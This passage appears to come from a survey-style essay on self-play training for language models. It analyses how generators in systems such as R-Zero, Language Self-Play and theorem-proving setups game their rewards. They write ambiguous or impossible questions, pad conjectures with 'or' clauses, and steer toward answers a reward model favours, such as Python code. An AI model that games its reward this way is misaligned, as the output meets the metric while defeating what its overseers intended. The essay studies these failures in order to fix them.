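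Rewards can also affect how much the solver gains even when every task is valid. *Explorer-Zero* compares its method with a generator that bases every task on actions it has already carried out, much as Alice did in asymmetric self-play. The solver paired with that generator earned reward only for finishing the whole task. Explorer-Zero, which also rewards intermediate steps, did better in all three environments tested.

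In *CompassPlay*, the generator produced near copies of theorems. A gate that checked only validity would have let them through, and stopping them required a change to the generator's reward.

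## Maths questions without an answer key: wrong labels and superficial variety

A computer can't check whether a maths question written in ordinary English has an answer by running it, as it can with a Python puzzle. A system that practises on such questions therefore has no answer key or validity check unless people or a stronger model supply them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses neither an answer key nor a validity check. Its generator and solver start as two copies of the same language model. The solver's answers determine the generator's reward, which questions enter the training pool, and what counts as correct.

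### How R-Zero writes its own answer key

One iteration of R-Zero runs as follows.

1. The generator writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The generator's reward depends on s, the share of answers that match the most common one. The solver does not change during this stage.
2. After five training steps, the generator writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times.
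3. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The most common answer becomes the label.
4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, the earlier learnability score with s measuring agreement between answers instead of success. It peaks when five of the ten answers match. To discourage repetition, a program groups similar questions in each batch using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. This penalty is fairly mild. If a quarter of the batch follows one template, each of those questions loses 0.25, so one with five matching answers still earns 0.75.

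Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a mathematical bound. The distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least s(1 − s)/(2β²), where β controls how strongly training favours varied output. The bound is highest at s = ½, which suggests that questions with this value offer the most to learn. However, "best" here is measured by the reward that the solver trains on, and with majority labels the best possible solver always repeats the majority answer, whether or not it is correct.

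### Full marks for an ambiguous question

Suppose a question asks how many ways five people can sit at a round table. The answer is 24 if moving everyone one chair to the left counts as the same arrangement, and 120 if it doesn't. If the solver gives each answer five times, the generator gets the full reward of 1. The split varies by chance, so a question whose two readings are equally likely to be chosen receives about 0.75 on average and passes the filter 89% of the time. A sound question that the solver gets right half the time does equally well if the solver's wrong answers are all different.

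The filter catches some bad questions. If a question makes so little sense that no answer appears more than twice, it scores at most 0.4 and never enters the pool. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the filter as an implicit quality control, and removing it lowered the solver's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter can't distinguish a question that is ambiguous between two readings from one that is productively difficult.

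The solver could never learn to predict the tutor's coin toss, but it can learn a majority label. If the label is 24, it can learn to say 24, which at best teaches it a convention. If similar questions about round tables are labelled 24 and 120 by chance, their effects on the solver cancel out. A shared mistake does more harm because it becomes the label. If six of ten answers make the same error, the question earns 0.8 and the solver is rewarded for repeating the error, much as the self-agreement solvers were on Python puzzles.

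Published examples show how easily a bad question can pass for a hard one. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which tries to repair R-Zero, prints five number-theory questions, one from each training iteration, to illustrate growing sophistication. Two of them have no answer. The first iteration's question asks for a number n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n, which is impossible because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The fifth iteration's question defines n as "super-divisible" if a certain quantity leaves a prime remainder when divided by every divisor of n. No number qualifies, because 1 is always a divisor and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime. The second iteration's question combines conditions on cubes, digits and prime factors, but its answer is 1.

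A solver given an impossible question will often produce a number anyway. If about half its attempts produce the same number, the generator receives the maximum reward and that number is recorded as the correct answer.

### Accuracy of the labels, and the solver's gains

Huang and colleagues had two outside models check the labels as training went on. GPT-4o judged 200 questions from each of the first three iterations, and Gemini judged larger samples from four iterations. The last column gives the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks.

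| Iteration | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Solver's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5 |

The first iteration raised the average by 5.5 points, the next two added only about one point together, and the fourth lowered it by 2.6. The gains from the second and third iterations are uncertain because different tables in the paper give the average after the third as 49.07, 49.12 and 49.93.

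The questions became harder, as intended. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first iteration got 59% of that iteration's questions right, but only 47% of the third iteration's. Harder questions also make the majority answer less reliable, so the answer key gets less accurate as the generator gets better at its task. The two judges differ by 14 points on the third iteration, more than sampling error would explain. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers picked the questions, and some from questions that have no single correct answer.

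With questions from an untrained generator as a baseline, the 4B solver scored 45.0, compared with 49.9 with questions from R-Zero's trained generator. The 8B solver started at 48.6 and reached 52.1 with the untrained generator and 53.7 with the trained one. Training the generator helped in both cases, but most of the 8B solver's gain came from practising on questions the base model wrote without that training.

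Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels, the obvious explanation, are the main cause of the later decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model peaked at 49%. If each figure describes the questions that produced the peak, as the labelling of the data suggests, this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the small model then declined on the next set of questions, with 53% correct labels, and the 4B model declined on a set with 42%. Still, no single threshold fits both models, since the 4B model improved with 49% correct labels and the small one declined with 53%. A small model may tolerate fewer wrong labels, or something else may be going wrong at the same time.

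Another experiment tested whether one model should act as both generator and solver, a possible cause of the collapse in the Python experiments. When the two roles shared all their parameters, label accuracy, as judged by Gemini, fell from 63% at the start to 33% by the third iteration. The mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after the first iteration and fell to 43.9 after the fourth. Separate models did better throughout but eventually declined too.

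### The same skill in different words

Li and colleagues blame much of the decline on repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. They call this the diversity illusion and describe two forms. In the local form, the generator returns to questions from earlier iterations, because the penalty compares questions only within the current batch. In the surface form, questions differ in wording but need nearly the same reasoning. For example, one question is about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits, and another is about the wheels of cars and motorcycles.

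The examples come from real output. Three questions ask for the arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, and differ only in how they begin. Three more ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, which are 3, 4 and 5 in one question and 5, 7 and 11 in another.

R-Diverse translates each question into code to compare skills instead of wording. A language model writes a short Python function that would solve the question, with the numbers moved into a list of inputs and names such as "rabbits" replaced by x and y. An embedding model then compares these functions. The chicken and motorcycle questions both become two equations with two unknowns, so their similarity is high even though the stories share few words.

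R-Diverse uses this measure within each batch and also against a memory of all questions that passed the filter in earlier iterations. If m is a new question's highest similarity to any remembered question and a is its average similarity to all of them, the added penalty is

½·max(0, m − 0.5) + ½·max(0, a − 0.25).

The highest similarity detects copies of a particular question, and the average discourages questions from a crowded area even if they aren't exact copies. Li and colleagues scale the reward for an even split to 0.5, so an exact copy loses at least half of the maximum. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set so that it doesn't forget earlier skills as the generator produces new questions.

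In the R-Diverse experiments with the 4B model, plain R-Zero's score fell from 49.1 after three iterations to 42.9 after five, almost back to where it started. R-Diverse's score rose at every iteration and reached 52.6. With the 8B model, R-Diverse reached 56.5 after five iterations, while R-Zero had dropped to 53.1. Removing the memory system from R-Diverse lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, and removing the code-based comparison lowered it by 2.1.

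GPT-4o also judged whether each new question duplicated any of its three nearest predecessors. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse. These levels depend on a strict standard, because GPT-4o was told to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique and to favour "duplicate" when in doubt. The memory also grows with each iteration, so later questions have more predecessors they might resemble. This could account for part of R-Zero's rise, but it makes the fall under R-Diverse more impressive.

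The code comparison can treat questions of different difficulty as equivalent. In the divisibility example, the answer is obvious for the numbers 3, 4 and 5 (n = 3) but takes some work for 5, 7 and 11 (n = 20). A more serious problem is that the prompt tells the translating model to infer the most likely meaning of a flawed question and write code for that. Li and colleagues count a question about painting ten houses as the same colouring problem as one in which a mayor gives each of 20 houses a "unique color" from a palette of ten. Read literally, the mayor's task is impossible. The solver still receives the flawed wording, and a majority vote still supplies the question's label. Asking the translating model to flag such questions would be a natural addition, since it already has to work out what each question means.

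### Blocking words at random

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, try to reduce repetition without measuring it. Before each batch, a program blocks a random 15% or 25% of the word-pieces in the generator's vocabulary, exempting only those needed for formatting. Because the selection changes with each batch, the generator can work around a blocked word but cannot rely on a fixed template always being available. The block applies both while the generator trains and when it writes questions for the solver.

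The test used a modified version of R-Zero in which the solver's label is the answer that the generator wrote with the question, not the solver's majority answer. The average over six mathematics benchmarks after five iterations comes from three runs per setting. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, judged the questions from the last iteration. The table shows the results of blocking 25% of the vocabulary, and its percentages are shares of the questions in the band.

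| | 4B, no blocking | 4B, blocking | 8B, no blocking | 8B, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the band of 30–70% agreement | 946 | 1,222 | 510 | 1,408 |
| Judged well-posed | 850 (90%) | 925 (76%) | 465 (91%) | 1,112 (79%) |
| Judged to have a correct answer | 275 (29%) | 269 (22%) | 163 (32%) | 325 (23%) |
| Solver's average score | 38.3 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 43.8 |

Blocking words helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. Dineen and colleagues attribute this to capacity, since a larger model has more ways of saying the same thing and can work around missing words. Blocking only 15% raised the 4B score slightly, to 39.3, which fits that explanation. The quality of the added questions may also matter. At 8B, blocking doubled the number of questions with a correct answer, while at 4B it added only questions that were ill-posed or wrongly answered. Two model sizes are too few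 to choose between these explanations, and both may be right.

The 8B run without blocking also failed differently from a generator that exploits its reward, because both its reward and its questions were poor. In one iteration, the average share of agreeing answers rose from 0.71 to 0.92, so most questions had become too easy to be rewarded. By the end, only 6.4% of questions fell within the band. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout, so anyone monitoring only those would have missed the change.

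More varied questions might help only because they come with more usable labels. To test this, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini solve every question in the final sets from the 8B runs and kept those where its answer matched the label, between 20% and 31% of each set. A fresh 4B model averaged 41.3 over seven benchmarks after training on the kept questions from the run with blocking, compared with 38.2 for those from the plain run and 30.1 without training. Variety therefore seems to help even when the labels are sound. Most of the 3.1-point difference between the two runs comes from two of the seven benchmarks, so its size is uncertain.

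R-Diverse adds a measured penalty to the reward, so a generator could in principle learn what the measure overlooks, such as an old problem whose code looks new. Blocking words adds nothing to the reward that a generator could exploit, but it doesn't require questions to test a new skill. A generator that can't write "rabbits" can pose the same problem about hens and goats. In practice, blocking words did make the questions more varied by several measures of meaning as well as wording, but a larger share of them were ill-posed.

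The scores don't show whether R-Diverse or blocking words works better. With the 4B model, R-Diverse finished almost ten points above R-Zero after five iterations, while blocking words gained at most one point. With the 8B model, R-Diverse gained 3.4 points and blocking words gained 4.4. But the benchmarks and labels differ, and so do the baseline results. Li and colleagues' 4B run of R-Zero fell back to the level of the untrained model, while Dineen and colleagues' 4B baseline finished eight points above that level.

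### Any disagreement earns full marks

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward for arithmetic and algebra. The solver answers each question four times, and the majority answer again serves as the label. The generator earns 0 if all four answers agree or all four differ, and 1 otherwise.

This reward can favour an ambiguous question over a sound one. If the solver is equally likely to choose either of two readings, its four answers include both readings 87.5% of the time, and the generator then receives a reward of 1. Suppose instead that the solver gets a sound question right half the time and makes a different mistake whenever it is wrong. Exactly two or three of its four answers then agree only 62.5% of the time, and otherwise the generator receives nothing. The ambiguous question is therefore more likely to look like one at the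 frontier of the solver's ability, because scattered mistakes can make the sound question look too hard.

For programming tasks, the generator writes five unit tests along with each problem and receives a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. If just one test is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, so the generator gets the full reward however good the solver becomes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system checks whether questions are reasonable, but they do not report that the generator learned to exploit wrong tests.

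One of their samples shows how a label could be wrong. After 20 training steps, the generator produced the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver calculated the division as roughly 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235. If most attempts drop the fraction in the same way, 235 will be labelled correct.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the solver's accuracy still rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Much of the gain on equations seems to have come from learning to format answers correctly, since a solver rewarded only for correct formatting reached 55%. Training the generator added little. With a generator that never changed, the solver reached 93% on multiplication and 56% on equations, about one to four points below the best-performing schedule. Chen and colleagues report the best test score from each run,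 which inflates all of these figures.

Targeting a band of solve rates can also fail in either direction. In Allen and Stäblein's *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, number puzzles became too easy under one configuration and too hard under another. The paper is a Stanford course project that used a 0.5B model, 50 test problems and one run per setting.

### A game in which the generator wants bad answers

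Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use the minimax game that led maze generators to seal off the goal. Their tasks are general instructions instead of mathematics questions. One language model plays both generator and solver, and a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the solver's responses. The generator earns −V, where V is the average score of the responses to its instruction.

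The easiest way for the generator to get bad responses would be to write gibberish. Kuba and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. A string of random characters is very improbable under the original model, so the penalty for learning to write one exceeds the reward. The penalty works less well against fluent requests that nobody can fulfil, because those look like ordinary text.

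The printed examples drift that way. After 500 iterations, the generator produced a question about the difference between Montessori and traditional classrooms. After 1,000, it produced a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it produced a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. Three examples are weak evidence, but they resemble what one would expect from a reward for failure when no program can check whether a task is possible.

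Kuba and colleagues report that some runs eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even where code clearly didn't help, because the reward model scored such answers highly. The solver was gaming the reward model, and the generator then trained on scores that no longer measured answer quality.

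Kuba and colleagues added a second score to prevent this. The original model rates each instruction and its response from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion met, such as a clear instruction or a response that answers the core of the instruction. The solver earns this score plus the reward model's score. The generator earns V_Q − V, where V_Q is the average of the new score. They found that training with the added score could continue effectively without limit.

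The repair has an odd side effect on the generator's incentives. Five of the seven criteria concern the response and only two concern the instruction, so the generator's reward is highest when the original model rates a response highly and the reward model rates it poorly. The disagreement might come from a hard instruction that brings out a subtle mistake, or from an instruction on which one of the two models is unreliable.

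On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a 3B model trained with the second score beat its original version in 40.6% of comparisons. It won 40.1% when trained without the second score, and 40.9% when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. An unchanged model would win about a third of comparisons and tie another third. These results show that self-play can match training on a ready-made dataset in this setting. We can learn little from them about the second score's effect on gaming, because the win rates with and without it differ by only half a point and this experiment used a different reward model from the one that favoured Python.

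### Whether self-play runs out of information

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play stalls once its data stops adding learnable structure, rather than because the reward is poorly optimized. This could explain these plateaus too. They call for more capacity, outside information and a loop whose roles develop asymmetrically.

Vocabulary dropout provides a partial test, because Dineen and colleagues measured this kind of structure directly. Their measure, epiplexity, tracks how much a model learns about a set of questions as it reads them. Under plain R-Zero, epiplexity levelled off after the second iteration. With vocabulary dropout, it was about 35% higher, and the 8B solver's score rose, as Liu and colleagues would predict.

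With the 4B model, every measure of diversity improved under blocking, but the solver's score fell from 38.3 to 36.5. One reason may be that a solver can learn a consistent pattern from questions whose answers are wrong. For example, a set of exercises in which every division drops its remainder follows a short rule that a model can learn easily. The exercises would score well on a measure of learnable structure, because it doesn't account for whether the answers are right, while the solver got worse at division.

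R-Diverse changed the generator's reward and added some practice on old questions, but kept R-Zero's majority voting, base model and source of questions. Its gains continued for five iterations, while R-Zero's ended after three, so a better reward can delay the plateau considerably. Liu and colleagues could reply that the new reward worked by continuing to produce new structure, which also fits the result. Still, the result suggests that R-Zero had plenty left to learn from its own questions when it began to decline.

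The evidence on capacity and outside information is weaker. In R-Zero, larger models declined later, the 0.6B model after one iteration and the 4B model after three, which is consistent with a capacity limit. But no model grew during training, so this doesn't test the proposed remedy. Mixing human-labelled questions into R-Zero's raised the 4B model's mathematics average from 49.9 to 51.0, but the human questions alone gave 50.6. A stronger generator is no substitute for new information. When Dineen and colleagues paired an 8B generator with a 4B solver, without blocking, the solver averaged 38.8, compared with 38.3 when both were 4B.

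The test with GPT-5-mini's answers comes closest to separating the effect of information from that of label accuracy, because it compares more and less varied questions that all have checked labels. A complementary experiment would train two solvers on the same questions, one with majority labels and one with checked answers. If the solver with checked answers kept improving after the other began to decline, wrong labels would be a major cause of the decline. If both stalled together, Liu and colleagues' explanation would be much better supported.

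## Theorem conjectures that grew complex without becoming useful

Formal theorem proving removes the problem of wrong labels. In a language such as Lean, a theorem and its proof are both code, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. A false theorem normally has no proof, so the solver never succeeds on it and the generator gets no credit. The generator therefore has to write true theorems that the solver can sometimes prove, but a theorem can meet both conditions and still be poor practice for the solver.

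A conjecture can be valid merely because its premises contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so a proof checker will accept a proof of "if n is both even and odd, then n is a perfect cube".

### Length as a cheap source of difficulty

Researchers in this field call a generated theorem a conjecture and the solver a prover. Minimo, an early system built by Poesia and colleagues in 2024, began with an untrained model and the axioms of a few areas such as arithmetic and group theory. Its goal was to generate conjectures that were hard but provable. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), Minimo's generator wrote longer and more complicated conjectures instead of deeper ones.

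One possible reason is that solvers fail more often on longer proofs. If a solver gets each routine step right 95% of the time, it completes a ten-step proof about 60% of the time and a thirty-step proof about 21% of the time. Lengthening the proof from ten steps to thirty therefore raises the generator's guarded failure reward from 0.40 to 0.79, although the longer proof needs no new idea.

Dong and Ma (2025) had to deal with needless complexity in *STP*, a system that started from a pretrained language model. The generator reads a theorem the solver has already proved, the theorem's proof, and one lemma from that proof, and writes a new theorem. It learns by imitating its best conjectures, which must have a solve rate above zero but no higher than a quarter and a proof that uses the given lemma.

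Neither condition detects needless complexity. One sample conjecture in *STP* takes three positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1 and claims that

a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4 and 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4.

This conjecture is simpler than its resemblance to a competition problem suggests. Every denominator in the second part equals 1, so that sum is 3, and every fraction in the first part is greater than 1. Dong and Ma print it only to show the format of the generator's output, so it may not have survived their filters.

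One of those filters measures elegance. For a conjecture c, the score is

E(c) = (length of the shortest correct proof found) / (length of c).

A statement of 200 characters with a 60-character proof scores 0.3, while a statement of 50 characters with a 150-character proof scores 3. In each round, the filter drops the lowest-scoring fifth of the conjectures.

This catches long statements with short proofs. It is less useful against a routine calculation that takes thirty steps, because the proof is long too. The cut-off is relative, so if every conjecture in a round were inelegant, four-fifths of them would still enter the generator's training data.

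Dong and Ma also saw topic collapse. After several rounds in early experiments, most conjectures were about algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorems included number theory. They attribute this partly to LeanWorkbook, their collection of target theorems, which contains many inequalities. Some lemmas, such as the fact that a square is never negative, also came up far more often than others, so Dong and Ma limited how many of the generator's prompts could contain the same lemma.

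Their other remedy changes how much each conjecture counts in training. For each theorem the solver has not yet proved, a program finds the most similar conjecture and raises its weight, up to a cap. For example, there might be eight conjectures about inequalities and two about number theory, with ten unproved theorems split evenly between the topics. If each theorem's most similar conjecture is on the same topic, the number-theory conjectures go from a fifth of the total weight to half. But the program can't supply a missing topic, because it only reweights what the generator has already written.

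With these measures, STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result. The conjectures were also somewhat useful as training data. When Dong and Ma left proofs of the conjectures out of a final round of training, the success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, was 58.3% instead of 61.2%.

### A judge in the generator's reward

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that earlier systems stall because the generator learns to exploit its reward over a long run. They trained for longer than earlier studies and added a language-model judge, the Guide. The Guide, the solver and the generator all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open-weight model trained to write Lean proofs.

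1. The generator reads each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new conjecture eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each conjecture for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The generator trains on a reward that combines the conjecture's difficulty with the Guide's score.

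The targets are 3,323 theorems from a large collection of mathematics problems that other researchers had translated automatically into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed theorems that existing provers could prove easily. Translation errors can make a theorem false, so they also removed any whose negation a prover could prove, and any that GPT-5 mini judged impossible. Some impossible targets may remain, in which case no method could prove 100% of them.

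The generator's reward is the product R_solve × R_guide. R_solve is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, but it drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or if p is among the highest 30% in the batch. Because this upper cutoff is relative to the batch, the easiest conjectures get no reward even when the whole batch is hard.

For the second factor, the Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. The score is

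R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero. Conclusions with several unrelated parts joined by "or" fall into this range.

Because the formula adds the ratings, a conjecture can make up for low relevance with simplicity. A clean theorem unrelated to the target can score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the generator earns 4 × 0.875 = 3.5. An equally clean, directly useful lemma scores 7, but if the solver proves it half the time, the generator also earns 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. Multiplying the failure rate by relevance alone would have separated the two more sharply.

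The rubric also has no rule against contradictory premises. It penalises premises that the proof doesn't need, but a proof that relies on a contradiction needs the premises that contradict each other. Bailey and colleagues do not report that their generator exploited this.

### Removing parts of the system

Bailey and colleagues measured progress by the cumulative solve rate, which counts a target as solved once any attempt has succeeded. To compare long runs, they fitted a curve to this rate:

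R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ the starting rate and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid and B set the curve's midpoint and steepness. The full system's ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best plain reinforcement learning method, which trained on the targets alone. The table lists the versions from least to most successful.

| Version | Generator reads an unsolved target | Generator's reward | Result on the targets |
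|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | No generator | – | Baseline |
| No conditioning | No | R_solve | No better than the baseline |
| Frozen generator | Yes | None | Better than the baseline |
| No Guide | Yes | R_solve | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Full system | Yes | R_solve × R_guide | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |

Without the Guide, the generator learned to make theorems look hard. The share of its conjectures with conclusions made of parts joined by "or" rose to over 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The conjectures' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length of those in the target set. Over the same period, the solver received far more theorems that it could prove and learn from, but it solved fewer target theorems than it did with the Guide.

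The generator probably uses "or" so much because it makes a theorem harder to prove without any risk of making it false. For example, the easy theorem "n² + n is even" can be extended with "or n + 3 is prime, or 7 divides n³". The longer statement is still true because only one part has to be, but the solver now has to work out which part to prove and will sometimes choose badly. Its solve rate falls without reaching zero, so the generator gets a higher reward. The solver gets practice at picking the provable part out of a list, which helps little with target theorems because they rarely contain such a list.

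Bailey and colleagues show what both generators wrote for the same target late in training. Proving the target required splitting it into cases by which side was longest. The generator with the Guide wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the sides, the assumption each case needs, while the generator without it wrote a convoluted statement full of "or".

The version without conditioning was given no target. It was prompted to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics, and its only reward was R_solve. This led to the clearest case of gaming in the study, because the generator kept earning reward for theorems of suitable difficulty while the solver proved no more targets than it would have with no generator.

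Keeping the generator fixed is the simplest way to prevent it from exploiting a reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* notes that AlphaProof, another theorem-proving system, uses a fixed language model as its generator. In Bailey and colleagues' test, a fixed generator helped for a while, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote. With fewer useful conjectures, the solver then trained mostly on the targets, as in plain reinforcement learning.

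Even the generator that filled its theorems with "or" led to better results than the frozen one. One reason may be that its output degenerated at around four million attempts, after the solver had had a long period of reasonable practice. The Guide could have seemed unnecessary in a study that stopped earlier.

### How much the Guide contributed

The two fitted ceilings, 67.1% and 65.5%, differ by 1.6 points, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they are cautious about differences smaller than that. If both ceilings vary independently by this much, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is as large as the observed gap. Dropping the last 30% of the full system's run also lowered its ceiling by 1.6%.

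These checks measure only how stable the curve is within one run. The comparison appears to use one run of each version, and a second run with different random choices might differ by more. The run with the Guide led at every point in training, but this adds only limited evidence, because a cumulative count that takes an early lead will often keep it.

There is stronger evidence that showing the generator a target helps. The no-Guide and no-conditioning versions both train the generator on R_solve alone, and differ mainly in that only the no-Guide version shows it an unsolved target. That version did substantially better than plain reinforcement learning, while the no-conditioning version did not improve on it. Most of the full system's lead therefore seems to come from conditioning, and a smaller, less certain part from the Guide.

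It is also unclear which part of the Guide was responsible for its effect. Bailey and colleagues wrote its prompt by trial and error. During a long test run, they read the generated theorems, identified flaws and told the Guide to penalize them. The rule that gives zero to long lists joined by "or" targets the same fault that appears without the Guide. A short program could count each "or" and apply a similar rule.

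Their central hypothesis is that a language model can judge whether a smaller problem will help with a larger one. To test it, they would need to remove only the relevance score and keep the complexity rule. If the results stayed the same, the Guide would be more like a hand-written filter than a judge of usefulness.

The Guide also differs slightly from the model the solver started from, so "self-guidance" is not an entirely accurate name for the method. Before fine-tuning, only 54.7% of the Guide's answers had the right format, so Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. This fixed the format but may also have passed on some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.

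Unlike the judge in OMNI-EPIC, the Guide gives scores that directly train the generator, so the generator could learn to exploit the Guide's mistakes. There is little sign that it did. The conjectures stayed close to the targets in length and form, and the solver kept proving new targets over 200 rounds. The average Guide score also stayed high, but that would happen too if the generator had learned to fool the Guide. Bailey and colleagues don't report human ratings of the conjectures, which would be a useful further check.

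The Guide's weights never change during training. Bailey and colleagues expect this to be too limiting for the hardest targets, because what makes a theorem helpful changes as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to give high scores to conjectures that soon led to a solved target. This would replace some of the hand-written rules with evidence about what helps the solver learn.

Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets the system solved and found that the solver trained on more of a target's conjectures as it got closer to solving that target. They take this as a sign that the conjectures helped, but a solver that was improving for any other reason would also begin to prove the conjectures first, since they are meant to be easier than the target. Withholding conjectures for a random half of the targets would show whether they made a difference.

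Another comparison makes the system look somewhat stronger than it should. Bailey and colleagues chose 1,346 targets because plain reinforcement learning had never solved them, and the full system solved almost 10%. But the full system had about eight million attempts, compared with four million for plain reinforcement learning, and a second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably have solved some of the targets too.

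The trained 7B model also solved more targets than a related 671B model. It overtook the larger model after 6.3 million attempts on targets and conjectures, while the larger model had only four attempts at each target, about 13,000 in total. Bailey and colleagues use the larger model as a reference point for measuring progress, and the result doesn't show that the smaller model is the better prover.

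They also ran STP on the same targets, using Dong and Ma's published code. STP led at first, but the new system overtook it after about one million attempts. The two systems differ in several ways; for example, STP's generator builds on theorems the solver has already proved. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the Guide's effect either.

### When the solver stops varying its proofs

The generator can also run out of reward because of how the solver trains. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. The solver's entropy, a measure of how much its choices vary, fell rapidly, and the solver began to write nearly the same proof on every attempt.

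If a theorem has two promising approaches and only one works, a solver that tries each half the time succeeds in about four of eight attempts, and the generator can earn a reward. Once the solver always takes the same approach, it succeeds either every time or never. In Bailey and colleagues' run, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, which left the generator almost no reward to learn from. The system had essentially the same ceiling as CISPO with no generator.

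Entropy stayed stable with the method Bailey and colleagues chose instead. This method trains the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proves at most half the time, so it doesn't keep reinforcing proofs the solver already finds easily. They think the new theorems also helped keep the solver's proofs varied. They don't rule out CISPO, but say it would need an additional measure, such as an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

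Changing the generator's reward formula would not restore variety to the solver's proofs, and a proof checker that only accepts or rejects whole proofs gives no partial credit. This failure can still look like a fault in the generator, because the generator's reward vanishes and it stops improving.

### Why proving more theorems may add little knowledge

Chen and Li explain mathematically how a solver can prove more and more theorems without learning much. They treat theorems as points in a network, where two theorems are linked if every solver of a given kind has similar success rates on both. In the basic version of their system, the generator moves at random from a known theorem to one of its neighbours. If the solver can prove the new theorem often enough, it keeps the theorem and trains on it. The process then repeats.

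They prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove reliably then grows exponentially, provided the network is well connected. This means that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share 1/κ of the set's links lead outside it. If the solver fails to learn a share ε of its training theorems, the guaranteed growth factor per round is

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.02, the guaranteed minimum grows by about 25% per round.

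But the number of theorems a solver has proved can grow while its knowledge stays narrow. Chen and Li give the example of increasingly complex arithmetic problems. The conjectures full of "or" are an even simpler case. A solver that can prove a theorem A can also prove "A or B" for any statement B, so it could prove unlimited new theorems with one idea.

They therefore propose counting the theorems a solver can prove and those within τ steps of one, where τ is a small whole number. The solver might reach these nearby theorems by reducing them to something it already knows. In a well-connected network, a larger set of proved theorems also has more theorems nearby, so the two counts rank sets the same way. The rankings can differ when the network consists of clusters with few links between them.

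For example, suppose there are twelve theorems, six about sums and six about primes. Each theorem is linked to the other five in its group, and one extra link joins the groups. One solver has learned all six theorems about sums, and another has learned three from each group. With τ = 1, the first solver's count rises only from 6 to 7, because just one theorem about primes is one link away from a theorem it knows. The second solver's count rises from 6 to 12.

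A training program can't easily list everything a solver could reach, so Chen and Li define a measure on the training theorems themselves. Draw a theorem from the training distribution D and take τ random steps. Let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) the share of time that a very long random walk would spend there. The measure is

Div(D) = 1 / Σ_x (q(x)² / π(x)).

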